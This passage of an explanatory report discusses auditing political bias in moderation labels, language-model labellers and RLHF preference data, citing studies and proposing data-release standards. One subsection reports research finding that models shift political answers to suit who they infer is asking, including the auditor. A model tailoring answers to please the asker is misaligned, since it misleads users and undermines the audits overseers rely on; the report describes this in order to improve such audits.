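*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It compares ordinary training on the PRISM dataset with training on the preferences of panels chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to make a panel resemble the population. Retraining costs more than a statistical analysis of labels, but it tests what users would encounter. It can also show that a slant in the labels is too weak to affect the model.

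### Auditing a moderation team

For content moderation, an auditor can combine these methods without interrupting the work. The auditor can add matched pairs of posts that differ only in the author's apparent politics to the moderators' ordinary queue. A panel can then re-rate a sample of past decisions without seeing who wrote the posts, and the auditor can use the three-part model to distinguish strict moderators from partisan ones.

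The queue can introduce selection bias, because moderators often see a post only after users have reported it or a classifier has flagged it. Adding a random sample of posts that nobody reported would let the auditor estimate what the queue leaves out.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, argue that auditors should consider several groups affected by each decision: the people who post a claim, those it describes, those who read it and those who supply evidence about it. The groups auditors consider affect which errors they count. For example, moderators might wrongly flag 5% of accurate posts from each party but miss 40% of the false posts about Republicans and only 20% of those about Democrats. An audit that compared only how often each party's posts were wrongly flagged would find no bias, even though Republicans would suffer more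 from falsehoods about them.

Neumann and colleagues also cite research in which hate-speech detectors disproportionately marked tweets in African American English as toxic. Swapping the names on the tweets would miss this kind of bias because it depends on the wording. An auditor would have to change the dialect while keeping the meaning, which is much harder to do convincingly than changing a name.

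### When the labeller is a language model

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models as labellers. Models are easier to audit than people in one respect, because an auditor can show a model both versions of a claim in separate sessions, so it has no memory of the first when it labels the second.

Language models can be more biased by party names than people are. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* tested models on the Austrian statements and found that the Green Party's name raised the chance of a "positive" label by about 46 percentage points, more than twice its effect on human coders. The name of the right-wing Freedom Party strongly reduced that chance.

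Models also differ in which mistakes they make. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models on tweets that already had human labels. Mistral wrongly marked 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. On a related task, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets. By the human labels, 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion opposed it, but the three models' estimates ranged from 27.9% to 43.9%. Changing the prompt didn't reliably fix any of these problems.

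An audit that compares only totals can miss large errors. In a test on hate speech, Zephyr estimated that 43% of the tweets were hateful, exactly matching the human labels, but only because its errors cancelled out. It had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. Kotte therefore recommends labelling a sample by hand and counting missed cases and false alarms separately. An auditor looking for political bias should also count them separately for each party, because too many flags on one side and too few on the other can produce a correct total.

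These models had seven billion parameters and were far weaker than the best available in 2026, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current systems. The human labels could also be slanted, in which case some of the models' "errors" would be improvements.

#### Models that answer to suit the auditor

Asking a model about its political opinions is a poor substitute for testing its labels. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* asked six models to guess which answer a questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the questioner, they picked the answer more popular with Democrats 75% of the time. That was closer to their rate for a self-described progressive Democrat (87%) than for a conservative Republican (19%).

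The models' own answers shifted about eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one. The imbalance may be partly a ceiling effect, since models that already lean left have less room to move left. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed little, which fits the idea that the models answer by default as if to one.

The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the models reported that the asker wanted a Democratic answer even when the prompt gave no hint. But a model's answers may not depend on what it reports about the asker's wishes.

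The practical lesson for auditors is to vary who appears to be asking and report all the results. The study used opinion questions, so it didn't test whether models also change their labels to suit the person requesting them. An auditor could easily test this by asking a model to label the same claims on behalf of a conservative group, a progressive group and nobody in particular.

### Auditing preference data

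Preference data is harder to audit than moderation labels because raters usually answer one broad question: which answer is better? An answer can win because it is more accurate, because it is clearer, or because the rater likes its politics. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, these influences add up:

Log-odds of preferring answer A = accuracy advantage + style advantage + political advantage

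Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.0, good presentation 0.8 and agreeable politics 0.4. About 55% of the time, the rater will then choose a well-presented, politically agreeable but inaccurate answer over an accurate one that lacks both qualities, and the stored label will record only which answer won.

An auditor can separate the influences on raters' preferences by writing pairs of answers that differ in only one of them and showing the pairs in random order. The auditor could also ask raters to say separately which answer is more accurate, which is better written and which they prefer overall. But people who like an answer tend to rate it highly on everything, so the controlled pairs are better evidence.

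#### What WebGPT's raters had to judge

Raters' opinions about publishers can enter preference data, as the instructions for WebGPT show. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained this version of GPT-3 to search the web and cite its sources. They asked people to compare pairs of answers by considering how trustworthy the cited sources were and how well they supported each claim, then judging which answer was more useful overall. Raters did not have to check the facts independently, which would have been slow and difficult.

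This was a sensible way to get thousands of comparisons, but it made the reward model depend partly on which sources raters trusted. A rater who distrusted Fox News could mark down an answer for citing it, even if the quoted passage was correct. An auditor could measure this by showing raters the same answer and quotation attributed to two outlets. A preference for one outlet would not prove political bias, since it might be more reliable than the other. The test would be fairer if it paired left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that a balanced crowd trusts equally.

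#### Who the raters are

Most public preference datasets don't allow these comparisons, because they include little information about the people who made the choices. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three datasets, including HH, an early collection from Anthropic, and their own Community Alignment.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
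|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separates one rater's choices from another's | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Typical number of comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

PRISM records raters' demographics, but only one person rated each prompt, so an auditor can't compare how a liberal and a conservative chose between the same two answers. Community Alignment allows that comparison for 2,582 prompts. It covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and also records raters' political orientation, which makes it the best of the three for the audits described here.

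Publishers can sometimes improve an existing dataset by releasing individual scores they already have. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between raters, the HelpSteer2 dataset originally contained only the average of up to five people's scores, and a later update added each person's score. An average of 3 could mean that everyone gave a 3, or that liberals gave a 5 and conservatives a 1.

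Recording raters' politics doesn't help if they have no real choice to make. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. The rest of the time, a rater with traditional values would have to choose between four answers that didn't reflect them, and an audit of the ratings might find no bias. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the 15% to 60%.

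#### Raters under strain

Raters' judgements may also change during the job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They call this a rater state shift and propose a way to audit for it.

In a simple model, if a fraction f of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. If strain affects 20% of ratings and shifts them by 15 percentage points, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47, which adds about 0.12 to the learned gap in reward.

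Working together can also make the data less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and shared conditions produce a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, according to the correction used for the swap experiment.

These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the framework on real data, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderators, not preference raters. They plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of one open model, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style work. Testing their prediction that the preference grows with exposure to distressing material requires companies' private records.

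Checking for tiredness is still useful in political audits. If moderators judge election posts at the end of a long shift and sports posts at the start, tiredness could look like political bias. Auditors can guard against this by randomising the order of tasks or adding time on shift to the three-part model.

### What outsiders would need

X's Community Notes is the closest to a fully auditable labelling system. X publishes the algorithm and data for anyone to analyse, and the release of 1 October 2026 contained more than 235 million ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) used the public code to reproduce the status of 99.7% of notes. Under a similar rule, Meta's Community Notes publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation from the rule alone.

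Even X's data release leaves out contributors' stated politics, so researchers have to infer them from ratings. X also keeps only the newest version online, so Andreou and Sirivianos could not finish one of their tests on the data they had started with.

A publisher that wanted outsiders to run all the audits in this section would need to release the following.

| What to release | Why an auditor needs it |
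|---|---|
| Every individual label, with a code that identifies the same rater throughout | To estimate severity and error rates, and to retrain on different groups |
| Some items rated by at least ten people from different political sides | To compare judgements of the same item |
| Raters' political orientation, country and basic demographics | To measure the effect of a political match |
| The full instructions, and exactly what raters could see | To repeat the ratings with the source hidden or changed |
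| The speaker, outlet and topic of each item | To compare labels across parties and swap names |
| How items entered the queue, with a random sample of those left out | To detect selection bias |
| Calibration items, with the evidence for their answers | To find errors that most raters share |
| The time and order of each rating | To detect fatigue and changes in standards |
| Labels from raters whom the publisher removed, and the reason | To check whether quality control excluded one side |
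| The scoring code, any model and prompt used as a labeller, and dated copies of the data | To reproduce the scores later |

The main objection to such a release is privacy. A colleague could identify a rater from their politics, country, age and working hours, and people who label political content may face harassment. Publishers can reduce the risk by using broad categories, such as left, centre and right, and leaving out exact times. They could also keep the sensitive records private and run auditors' code on them, returning only totals. Outsiders would then have to trust that the publisher had used the complete records, so ideally an independent body would hold a copy.
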